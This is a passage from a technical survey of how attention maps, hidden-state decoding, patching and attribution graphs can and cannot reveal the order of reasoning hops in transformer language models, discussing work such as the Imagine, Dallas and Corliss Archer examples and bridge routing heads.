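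The mask also changes what an unfocused row looks like. "Portrayed" is the tenth word, and six of the ten words it can attend to belong to the outer sub-question, so uniform attention would put 0.60 of its weight there. From "Tell", the last word, uniform attention would put 0.33 there. Averaged over all 18 reading positions, uniform attention gives the outer sub-question 0.68 of the weight, although that sub-question has only a third of the words. The first word alone gets 0.19 and the last gets 0.003. Each row therefore needs its own baseline, calculated from the words visible at that position.

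The order of the prompt matters for the same reason. If the documents come before the question, the question's words can attend to them, and a researcher can check whether attention from "who portrayed" reaches Shirley Temple's name. If the question comes first, attention between the two can run only from the documents back to the question. BERT and similar encoders have no causal mask, so a method that works on them may fail on a language model that generates text.

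### Large weights on small vectors

A token's contribution to a head's output is its weight times its value vector. Consider an invented head that reads from two tokens, the marker at the start of the prompt and "portrayed":

| Token | Weight | Value vector | Length | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "portrayed" | 0.20 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.40 |

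The output is (0.08, 0.40). The start marker has four times the weight, but "portrayed" contributes five times as much.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, as a better measure than the weight alone, and calculated this product for BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT puts large weights on punctuation and on the markers that begin and separate texts, but these tokens mostly contributed little. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the heads tended to give it more weight where its vector was shorter. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06.

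Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency. If the same holds for a multi-hop question, a map of raw weights will overstate the importance of common words like "the" and "who" and understate the importance of rarer words like "Corliss".

The direction of a contribution also matters. If a third token contributed (0, −0.40), it would cancel "portrayed" completely, although the two contributions are equally long. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) addresses this by adding up the weighted value vectors of chosen tokens and converting the sum into scores for words in the model's vocabulary. For the Corliss Archer question, these scores could show whether attention to the inner sub-question makes "Shirley" more likely or does something unrelated.

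### Attention sinks

The start marker's large weight in the example is realistic. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token of a typical prompt. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it, while the causal mask stops them from changing its vector.

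A sink lets a head do almost nothing. The weights must sum to one, so even when a head has nothing to add, its weight has to go somewhere, and a sink is a harmless place for it. This works because, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows, the length of a head's output can't exceed the sum of each weight times the length of its vector, which is 0.48 in the example above. If nearly all the weight is on short vectors, the head leaves the reading position almost unchanged.

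Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the start marker otherwise. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest. They argue that attention sinks, such as the start marker, stop the layers from blending all the tokens together. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the effect spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the start marker.

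The sink acts like NoOp in a module network, except that each head can idle separately at each reading position. Leaving the start marker out of an attention map can therefore make an idle head look sharply focused.

Researchers disagree about whether sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites recent evidence that sinks hold global information that affects the output. In a text model with a causal mask, however, a start marker at the beginning of the input has the same vector whatever question follows, so it can't encode a sub-question.

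Even a large attention weight on a meaningful position doesn't show that the model used the information there. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) examines a head in Llama 3 8B that normally attends to the answer in a document. When the researchers replaced the answer with something like a punctuation mark and the model answered from memory, the head still attended to the replacement.

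### Attention rollout

A transformer mixes information between words in every layer, so by layer 20 the vector at "Tell" may contain most of the question.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tries to trace the weights back to the original words. It usually averages the heads in each layer into one matrix W of attention weights. Because each token also keeps its existing vector, rollout assumes that half the information at each layer comes from the token itself:

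A = 0.5W + 0.5I

where the identity matrix I stands for the token's own vector. Multiplying these matrices from the first layer up to layer l gives the rollout R for that layer:

R(l) = A(l) R(l−1)

Suppose "Tell" puts 0.50 of its attention on "portrayed" in layer 1, and the question mark puts 0.60 on "Tell" in layer 2. After both weights are halved, this path contributes 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 to the question mark's score for "portrayed". Rollout adds up the contributions of all such paths.

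Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token to see how much the prediction depended on it. The rank correlation between these effects and the raw attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. Rollout's correlation in the last layer was 0.71. On a sentiment task with a small version of BERT, the gain was negligible, with a correlation with gradients of 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

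Neither of these models had a causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that with one, rollout would favour the first tokens. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this. If every token puts at least a fixed share of its attention on the first token in each layer, the first token's accumulated share approaches 100% as layers are added. For example, if that minimum is 10% across 32 layers and rollout halves each layer's attention weights, the first token gets at least 81% of every row.

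*AtMan* (2023) tested attention rollout on a generative model. Rollout's average precision at finding the relevant text in SQuAD, a dataset of single-hop questions, was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. On images, rollout gave most of the score to the last two patches, possibly because of the model's attention mask.

Rollout has other weaknesses as an account of reasoning steps. It treats each attention weight as a share of information, which ignores the lengths of the value vectors, and it leaves out the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "information flow" only for what rollout encodes, not for how the model's vectors change. Rollout also obscures the order of the layers, because the row for layer 20 includes everything from layers 1 to 19.

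### Choosing heads

When heads are chosen because their attention maps resemble the expected decomposition, they have to be scored on a different set of questions, as in the test that Liu and colleagues ran on MuSiQue. With so many heads, some will match by luck. Among 1,024 heads that ordered the sub-questions at random, about one would get ten out of ten two-hop questions right.

Even heads chosen this way may not be the ones active at a particular token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied heads that copy a hidden string out of a long text. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads did this at any one step, but 238 different heads did it at least once. On average, only 28% of the heads active at either of two consecutive generated tokens were active at both.

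They also applied the idea to HotpotQA, scoring each head by its share of attention on the supporting facts, after leaving out the sink and the most recent tokens. Switching off the heads active at each step, a set that changes between steps, lowered the answers' F1 much more than switching off a fixed set of the same number of heads that are active on average. This comparison somewhat favours the changing set, because the researchers chose it by observing the same step they then disrupted. When they used each set to select passages for the model to read, the changing set gave a higher F1 for Llama 3.1 8B (55.9 against 51.0), but the fixed set did better for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B (53.9 against 49.9).

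A single head may also be the wrong unit to study. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's parameters into small, specialised components and finds that those in the attention layers usually span several heads, so one head's attention map could show only part of a lookup. Averaging over all the heads avoids this problem but mixes the useful heads with the idle ones.

Another useful check is whether a head responds to what a word is or to where it is. Urrutia and colleagues call a head positional if its weights stay at the same positions when the tokens move, and symbolic if the weights move with the tokens. Their number-jumping model needed positional heads to make the jumps. A second task, with the same chain structure but with steps linked by matching letters, needed only symbolic heads. In both tasks, the model reached its highest accuracy only once the heads had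 become clearly one type or the other. The model could also solve the letter task on much longer sequences than the number task.

Shuffling the words of a real question would destroy its meaning, but the reworded Corliss Archer question can serve instead. If a head's weight follows "who portrayed" to the start of the sentence, the head is responding to content. This is necessary for reading a sub-question but not sufficient, since a head that always attends to verbs would show the same shift.

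### Hou and colleagues' probe

Hou and colleagues tested whether attention weights contain the structure of a solution, even if no single head displays it. They gave a model a set of statements and a question, and represented the correct solution as a tree of statements. They then used a probe, a simple classifier, to try to recover the tree from the attention at the last token, averaged over heads within each layer. The probe first predicted which statements were useful, then the level of the tree at which each belonged. It labels a new case by finding the most similar labelled ones, so it has little capacity to learn the task itself.

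GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. LLaMA 7B judged statements in ProofWriter, a dataset of short logical proofs, and answered school science questions from the ARC dataset. The researchers ran the same probe on a model with random weights and rescaled the scores so that 0 means no better than the score on that model and 100 means perfect.

| Model and task | Useful statements | Level in the tree | Accuracy on the task (%) |
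|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training on the task | 6–26 | Under 1–21 | 0 |
| GPT-2 after training on the task | 77–94 | 88–98 | 91–99.6 |
| LLaMA, one-step proofs with 4 to 24 statements | 9–45 | 78–93 | 86–95 |
| LLaMA, science questions | 96–97 | 53–62 | 55–56 |

The trained GPT-2 gives the clearest result. Its attention carried little information about the tree before training and a great deal afterwards. Using only the early layers, the probe could pick out the k smallest numbers, but it couldn't reliably identify the k-th smallest until layer 10 of 12. In LLaMA, the score for useful statements levelled off by layer 2, while the score for their level in the tree kept rising until the middle layers. In these results, layer depth does seem to roughly follow the order of the reasoning steps.

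A successful probe shows that the information is present in the weights, but not that the model uses it, so the researchers also removed heads from GPT-2. Removing the 10% that focused most on numbers of a particular size sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the 40% that focused most on particular positions had little effect. GPT-2 therefore probably uses the size-sensitive heads to find the answer, but almost any method of finding the k-th smallest number would need such heads, including methods that don't follow the tree. For LLaMA the evidence is only correlational. Across random samples of proofs, accuracy correlated with the score for tree level at 0.71 and with the score for useful statements at 0.27.

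On the science questions, the probe identified the useful statements almost perfectly, but LLaMA still got nearly half of the questions wrong, so a readable tree does not guarantee a correct answer.

The trees were also very simple. For ProofWriter, the researchers kept only proofs of at most one step. The lower level of such a proof would normally contain facts and the upper level a rule, so the probe may partly have learned to tell facts from rules. The random model controls for differences that affect any transformer's attention, such as length, but not for differences that affect only a trained model's attention.

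Most importantly for multi-hop questions, the columns of these maps are whole statements. For LLaMA, the researchers merged all the question's tokens into one unit. The equivalent result for the Corliss Archer question would be which document the model needs first, not which words form the first sub-question.

### Attention from written reasoning to the question

When a model writes out its reasoning, each sentence can be treated as a step. Suppose it writes "Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer in the film" and then "She served as chief of protocol". A researcher can average the attention from each sentence to each question word to get a map with two rows, much like a controller's. If each sentence draws on its own sub-question, the first row should favour "who portrayed Corliss Archer" and the second should favour "government position". The causal mask lets both sentences attend to every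 question word because they come after the question.

In theory a transformer can work this way. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) analyses a toy task in which each written step attends to the clause of the problem that gives the next operation, and to the latest result. It shows that a transformer can learn to do this through training. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs by hand a transformer that writes the answer to each sub-question after the answers it depends on. Neither result comes from observing a language model answer an ordinary question.

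Most measurements on real models look at attention from the final answer. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined three small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The answers attended strongly to the reasoning and relatively little to the question. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports almost the opposite for one of the same models, with 71% of the attention on the question and 29% on the reasoning.

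The two results aren't directly comparable. The second covers only the last answer token on 15 arithmetic problems, while the first averages over all answer tokens on 100 harder ones. The 71% and 29% also add up to 100%, so the calculation either left out the attention sink or counted it as part of the question, which would inflate the question's share.

Length alone can produce such differences. Uniform attention puts 26% of its weight on an 18-token question when 50 tokens of reasoning follow it, and 3.5% when 500 do. The question's actual influence can fade too. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave small models pairs of different prompts followed by identical text and measured how much the models' internal vectors still differed. At the deeper layers' decay rates, the difference after about 1,000 tokens would be 5% to 10% of what it was after 16. For a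 two-row map, comparing the sub-questions within each row is therefore better than comparing the question's total share between rows.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also shuffles the written reasoning and checks how much of the attention remains, a control that would suit these maps. In Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, attention depended mainly on position, while in DeepSeek-R1 it depended much more on content. The same test on the question would shuffle the words of one sub-question and check whether the matching sentence still attends to that position.

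Copying is harder to rule out because it can produce the same attention pattern as a model following its own steps in order. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) finds that in correct solutions to arithmetic problems, attention moves steadily forward through the reasoning as the model writes its answer. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026), one head of Qwen3-8B shows the same diagonal line when it copies the phrase "Gary is round". In the Corliss Archer example, the first sentence repeats three stretches of the question ("Corliss Archer", "in the film" and "played" for "portrayed"), so attention to those words may only help the model write them. The words where the model adds new information, "Shirley Temple" and "chief of protocol", are better reading positions.

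*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly chose its positions by finding the tokens where long written solutions first go wrong. On one 50-step task, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling a wrong name. Switching off a single head at such a token often restored the right prediction. *Thought Anchors* (2025) averages attention between whole sentences and counts only pairs at least four sentences apart, which removes much of the attention that just links neighbouring text. It finds heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, but warns that their attention weights need not reflect causal links.

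The written text already gives the order of the steps, so these maps add less than a controller's would. They are useful for checking whether each sentence draws on the part of the question it appears to answer.

### Sub-questions from question tokens in current models

No published study appears to have recovered the sub-questions of a multi-hop question, and their order, from attention over the question's own tokens in a current language model. The closest is Liu and colleagues' MuSiQue test, which linked descriptions to bridge entities more often than chance. However, it measured attention from the question to the passages and did not test order.

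Song and colleagues do have something like successive steps. Their system runs on Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a model that turns texts into vectors for searching. Once the selected heads have found a clue for the next search, the system removes it from the question's vector Q by subtracting the part that points in the same direction as the clue's vector e:

Q′ = Q − (Q · e / e · e) e

If Q is (3, 4) and e is (2, 0), the remainder is (0, 4). For a question about the paternal grandmother of Princess Augusta of Waldeck-Pyrmont, an ordinary search kept returning King George II of Great Britain. After finding the clue "eldest daughter of George II" and subtracting it, the system ranked the correct George II, a prince of Waldeck and Pyrmont, higher.

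This resembles the subtraction in Zhou and colleagues' 2018 network and has the same drawback for reading off the sub-questions. The remainder is a single vector for the whole question, so it doesn't show which words the system has already dealt with.

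## Tracing the order of hops inside a language model

A language model's attention map shows which tokens a head draws on, but not what information those tokens' vectors held at the time. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The prompt comes with no documents, so the model has to recall both facts. As in the Corliss Archer question, the words for the second lookup come first.

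Suppose an attention head at "is" puts most of its weight on "Imagine" in layer 12. By then, the vector at "Imagine" might encode only the song, or it might already encode John Lennon or even Yoko Ono. The attention map would look the same in all three cases, although the model would be at a different stage of the hops in each. To tell these cases apart, researchers read or change the hidden states, which are the tokens' vectors after each layer.

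### Four tests on one prompt

The simplest way to read a hidden state is the logit lens. It multiplies the state by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's output into scores for the next word. If "John" scores highly at "Imagine", the state probably encodes Lennon. Another method, Patchscopes, uses the model itself to decode the state. Researchers write a second prompt that lists names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder, x. They replace the vector at x with the hidden state and let the model continue the text. If it starts to describe John Lennon, the state encoded him.

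Attention knockout blocks a route between two tokens. To stop "is" from drawing on "Imagine", researchers set the attention score between them to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. They usually do this in several neighbouring layers at once, because information can pass between the tokens in any of them. If the answer changes, it depended on that route. But a memorised link from the song to Yoko Ono would use the same route, so knockout can't distinguish two-hop reasoning from direct recall.

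Patching works on hidden states as it does on control vectors. For example, the state at "Thriller" in "The spouse of the performer of Thriller is" could replace the state at "Imagine" in the same sentence about "Imagine". If the model then outputs the name of a spouse of Michael Jackson, the state at that position determines whose spouse it names. Repeating the patch at each layer also shows when the relevant information moves to later tokens, because the patch stops having an effect once it has moved.

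An attribution graph breaks the hidden states into features, each of which ideally responds to one concept, and estimates how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. It can therefore show several paths to the same answer.

| Method | What it adds to an attention map | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading hidden states | Which entity is present at a token and layer | Whether the model uses it |
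| Attention knockout | Whether the answer depends on a route | What information took the route |
| Patching | Whether a state's contents determine the answer, and until which layer | Which part of the contents mattered |
| Attribution graph | Which concepts lead to the answer, and by which paths | Why the heads attend where they do |

### Recalling the bridge entity and using it

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested the two hops separately in three sizes of the open-weight model LLaMA-2. It used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is".

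For the first hop, they used the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" to measure the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist", and checked whether the original wording gave the higher score. For the second hop, they moved the hidden state slightly in the direction that raised this score fastest and checked whether the model's output became more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

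The table shows how often each test succeeded in the best layer. Chance is 50%.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, changing the song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, changing the relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models recalled the bridge entity more reliably but did not make better use of it. The second-hop test counts any movement in the right direction, however small, so 64% doesn't mean that Stevie Wonder determined the answer in 64% of cases.

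In the 7B model, both tests succeeded for up to 46% of prompts when the song changed, compared with 25% by chance. If the two successes were independent, we would expect about 0.71 × 0.64, or 45%, so the joint figure seems to add little to the separate ones. This check is rough because the best layers for the two tests differ slightly.

The averages also combine very different results for different types of prompt. On prompts asking who leads the country with a given anthem, the 70B model passed the first-hop test in up to 100% of cases and the second-hop test in up to 82%. Latent two-hop reasoning, in which the model doesn't write out the intermediate answer, therefore seems to depend heavily on the subject.

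### Bridge entities resolved too late

When the song changed, the 7B model's recall of the bridge entity peaked in its last layer, which would leave no later layers for a second hop. Using Patchscopes on the same model, however, Biran and colleagues found that the bridge entity became readable at layer 8.9 on average in queries the model answered correctly. The two measures differ, but they also found that early hidden states can encode an entity that the logit lens doesn't rank among the top words. The apparent order of the hops can therefore depend on the method used to decode the hidden states.

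Their dataset has 82,020 two-hop queries, which they tested on six open models. To reduce shortcuts, they dropped a query if the model could still answer without the song or without "performer". They then compared queries that each model answered correctly with queries that it got wrong despite answering both lookups correctly by themselves. For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the average first layers were:

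| Event | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information passes from "Imagine" to "is" | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Answer readable at "is" | 13.5 | 17.2 |

"Imagine" and "is" stand for the matching tokens in every query. In the correct cases, the events follow the order of the hops. In the incorrect cases, information passes to the last token before the bridge entity is readable, so the last token may receive information about the song instead of the singer. The model may then have to do the second hop in later layers, which may not hold the fact about Lennon's spouse.

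The middle row needs some caution because it combines knockout over seven layers with two decoding tests, and for incorrect queries, any change in the generated text counted as an effect. The delay is clearest in this model. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared 0.2 to 3.0 layers later in incorrect cases, and in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. All the averages exclude cases where Patchscopes never found the entity. For the bridge entity at "Imagine", that was between 22% and 59% of cases.

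To test whether more layers would help, Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching, which copies a token's hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token and reruns the model from there. This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and token. An answer counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. Still, the result fits the idea that these models had stored both facts but had too few suitable layers left to combine them.

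### Two paths from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the original neurons. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the simplified graph contains these paths:

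```
Dallas  ---> Texas ------------> Austin
capital ---> say a capital ----> Austin
Dallas  -----------------------> Austin
```

One path is the two-hop route through the bridge entity, Texas. Another links the city directly to the answer, as if the model had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The word "capital", which belongs to the second sub-question, activates features independently of Texas. So even on the two-hop route, the model prepares part of the second hop alongside the first, and only combining "capital" with Texas has to come later.

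Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model complete the prompt with something other than a capital. The strongest evidence came from suppressing the Texas features and activating those for California, which made the model answer "Sacramento".

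This swap is more specific than copying a whole hidden state from another prompt, because the word "Dallas" and its features stay in place. It shows that the model uses the U.S. state to choose the capital. The direct path from Dallas remained, so the two-hop path must be able to override it, at least when the California features are turned up that far. The swap doesn't measure how much each path contributes without intervention.

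Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths in almost every prompt they studied. But they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes.

The Texas step does not seem to be specific to Claude or to the replacement features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced the same task in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the model's own neurons. It found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing those neurons' activity changed the answer. Anthropic has also released tools for drawing attribution graphs of open models, and Neuronpedia's *Graph Updates* uses them to suppress two steps of the Dallas example.

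Both the Claude graphs and Arora and colleagues' method treat the attention weights as fixed. They can trace information about Texas through a head, but they can't explain why the head attended to the token it came from. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing part. If the vectors behind a head's query and key are sums of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

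s = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ · Wgⱼ

where fᵢ are the features at the reading token, gⱼ are those at the other token, and W holds the head's learned parameters. Bias and error terms complete the sum. For a two-hop prompt, the largest terms could show whether a head attends to "Dallas" because it is a place, because the model has already identified Texas there, or for some other reason.

Kamath and colleagues also found that heads can compensate for one another. In a prompt about a repeated name, they had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the heads to alter the model's prediction. When they held the remaining heads' attention fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many. A head that seems inactive in the original map may therefore take over when another head fails, so removing one head at a time can make a route look unimportant.

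### Answers that become readable before bridge entities

The Imagine and Dallas prompts have only two hops. *Layer-Order Inversion* extended the decoding test to questions with up to four hops, taken from MQuAKE, a dataset that includes the intermediate facts. It tested GPT-J-6B, from 2021, and Llama 3 8B. The main analysis used questions where a model correctly answered both the full question and each of its single-hop questions.

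If the layers follow the hops, the first bridge entity should become readable at the starting entity's name before the final answer becomes readable at the last token. The researchers used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer for each. The results for Llama 3 8B are:

| Hops | First bridge entity (average layer) | Final answer (average layer) | Answer first | Same layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% | 5.4% |
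| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% | 12.9% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% | 10.4% |

The percentages cover only questions where both entities were readable: 258 with two hops, 185 with three and 116 with four. If the order were random apart from the ties, the answer would come first in about 47%, 44% and 45% of them, respectively. The expected order is therefore somewhat more common with two hops, neither order is much more common with three, and the reverse order is clearly much more common with four.

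The averages are less convincing. Patchscopes can produce common places by accident when it decodes early layers, so the researchers also removed the generations least similar to the question. The answer's average lead on four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 with one of the two strictest filters and 0.2 with the other. On average, the final answer in GPT-J never appeared before the first bridge entity, with or without filtering.

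*Layer-Order Inversion* complicates the sequence that Biran and colleagues describe, even on two-hop questions. They looked for the answer only at the last token, but in Llama 3 8B, *Layer-Order Inversion* also found it at the starting entity's name, at layer 5.2 on average, soon after the bridge entity at layer 4.6. In the Imagine prompt, "spouse" and "performer" both come before the song's title, so a model could begin both hops at the title.

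The paper proposes a recall-and-extract account of these results. Early feed-forward layers recall many facts that might be relevant, including facts for later hops, and attention in deeper layers extracts the ones that fit the question. At the last token, the surrounding words may be enough for the model to recall a likely answer before it has worked through the chain of hops. The paper calls this an "intuition-like signal".

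Mathematically, it treats the answer's probability as a sum over paths π through the model:

P(answer) = Σ P(π) × P(answer given π)

As an invented example, suppose a model gives a hop-by-hop path a weight of 0.6 and direct recall a weight of 0.4. The hop-by-hop path gets each of two lookups right with probability 0.9, and direct recall is right half the time. The model's overall accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 0.69, with direct recall supplying 0.20 of it. So a model can use its bridge entities and still get some of its accuracy from another path.

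The researchers also tested which activations affect the answer. They ran the model with random noise added to the starting entity, took one activation from that run, and put it into a normal run. They measured the activation's importance by how much the correct answer's probability dropped. In GPT-J, early activations at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the starting entity, and their effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, early activations at the last few tokens mattered much less than those at the starting entity. Disrupting late attention at the last token clearly lowered the answer's probability, and the drop was larger for questions with more hops.

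The early answer seems to influence the weaker model's output considerably, but it may be mostly a by-product in the stronger model. The inversion was clearest in Llama, where the early signal had the smaller effect. An answer that can be read early therefore does not necessarily cause the model's final answer.

The paper also reinterprets the earlier experiments. Blocking attention to the last token could prevent direct recall at that token, and back-patching could strengthen recall that was too weak the first time. Both explanations are possible because neither experiment controls which information moves. The Texas swap is harder to explain by direct recall, because the answer changed to match the new bridge entity while the city stayed the same.

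### Heads that carry the bridge entity

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, asked whether a model uses the same attention heads to answer a two-hop question in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on their own multilingual version of Biran and colleagues' dataset. For each language, they kept questions where the model knew both facts but failed when the starting entity or the first relation was missing.

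They scored the importance of each head h by how strongly the model's error responded to scaling the head's output, and combined three such scores:

score(h) = z(first hop) + z(two hops) − z(second hop)

Here z puts the scores on a common scale. The second hop counts against a head because that question already names the bridge entity, so a head that only carries the bridge entity forward should matter less there. A head joined the general pool if it ranked highly in all five languages and replacing its output with its average made the correct answer less likely. Other heads formed pools for single languages.

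The next table gives the results for the four languages other than English. Loss is the negative log probability of the correct answer.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| General heads, out of 5,120 | 70 | 42 |
| Heads specific to one language | 8–31 | 28–87 |
| Rise in loss without the general heads | 1.68–2.07 | 0.84–1.15 |
| Rise in loss without random heads | 0.040–0.053 | 0.009–0.020 |
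| Failures fixed by doubling the general heads' output | 36.9–51.7% | 12.0–34.8% |
| Failures fixed by doubling random heads' output (average) | 10.2% | 5.4% |

The random sets had the same number of heads in the same layers. For Korean questions in Llama, the loss figures mean that the correct answer's typical probability fell from about 0.49 to 0.06 without the general heads, but only to 0.46 without random ones. Kim and colleagues report effects 39 to 89 times the random baseline. The absolute figures are a better guide, because the 89 is for Spanish in Qwen, which has a tiny baseline and the smallest absolute effect in the table.

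The last two rows cover questions that the model got right in English but wrong in the other language. Doubling the general heads' output corrected many of these answers without any training, so the model could recall the necessary facts. The language-specific heads had smaller effects, and different languages shared few of them.

These results show convincingly that the general heads matter for two-hop questions, but it is less certain that these heads carry the bridge entity. Their ranking is almost the same as a ranking by importance for two-hop questions alone (correlation 0.962). Kim and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity only when selecting the language-specific heads, and they decoded the hidden state of the whole layer, which includes contributions from other heads. A stricter test would remove an equal number of heads that matter for single-hop questions. If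 that harmed two-hop answers less, it would be better evidence that the general heads have a special role in joining the hops.

The heads' location does fit such a role. In Llama, the heads cluster between layers 14 and 38 of 80. In the closely related Llama 3 70B, Biran and colleagues found that, on average, the bridge entity became readable at layer 27.1 and information reached the last token at layer 29.1.

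### Whether the two accounts conflict

*Layer-Order Inversion* reports that the answer can appear before the bridge entity, while Kim and colleagues report that a set of heads carries the bridge entity to the answer. These findings need not conflict, because the two papers measured different things on different questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* measured when entities become readable, and the reversal was common only with more than two hops. Kim and colleagues measured which heads affect the answer, using only two-hop questions. They also removed many questions that the model might answer by direct recall, whereas *Layer-Order Inversion* kept any question if the model answered it and all its single-hop questions correctly.

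The recall-and-extract account requires heads that select information late in the computation, and bridge routing heads could be among them. A model might recall a likely answer early, receive the bridge entity later through these heads, and then strengthen or replace the early answer. In that case, both papers' accounts would be correct for the same question.

They would conflict over a four-hop question if the early answer alone determined the output. To test this, researchers could choose questions where the answer is readable first, replace the first bridge entity with a different one, and see whether the final answer changes to match. If it does, the model still depends on the chain even though the layer order is reversed. If it doesn't, the bridge entity was probably not needed. Removing the general heads on the same questions would then show whether they matter for longer chains. Neither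 paper combines these tests.

### Reading order from attention in these models

The conflict is therefore smaller than it seems, but both accounts make it harder to read the order of hops from attention. A map of how Kim and colleagues' general heads attend from "is" to the rest of the Imagine prompt would show something the model uses, because these heads affect the answer. But the heads span about 25 layers in Llama, and the experiments changed them all together, so the results don't show that one head handles the first hop and a later head the second.

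The attention weights may not even differ between correct and incorrect answers. Kim and colleagues found that the size of the general heads' outputs differed by only about 1% between the two cases. In written reasoning, Li and colleagues found that six of the ten heads that contributed most to a correct word were also among the top ten for a wrong one. These heads pass on whatever earlier layers have produced, so their attention could look much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

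For the Imagine prompt, a convincing claim about order would need evidence from several methods. John Lennon should be readable at "Imagine" before the layers where blocking attention to that word changes the answer. Replacing only his features with another singer's should change the answer to that singer's spouse. The attention map can help find which route to block, but the evidence for the order comes from the other tests. Even if those tests succeed, a direct path may also contribute to the answer.

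All of this evidence comes from a narrow range of prompts and models. The prompts are mostly short factual statements or questions without accompanying documents, and apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the models are open ones, many of them small. In HotpotQA, the documents supply the facts, so a model can copy Shirley Temple's name from a paragraph instead of recalling it in its early layers. Models that reason in writing also avoid the problem of identifying the bridge entity too late in the layers. Once a model has written "John Lennon", his name enters the first layer like any other word, so every layer is available for the second hop.
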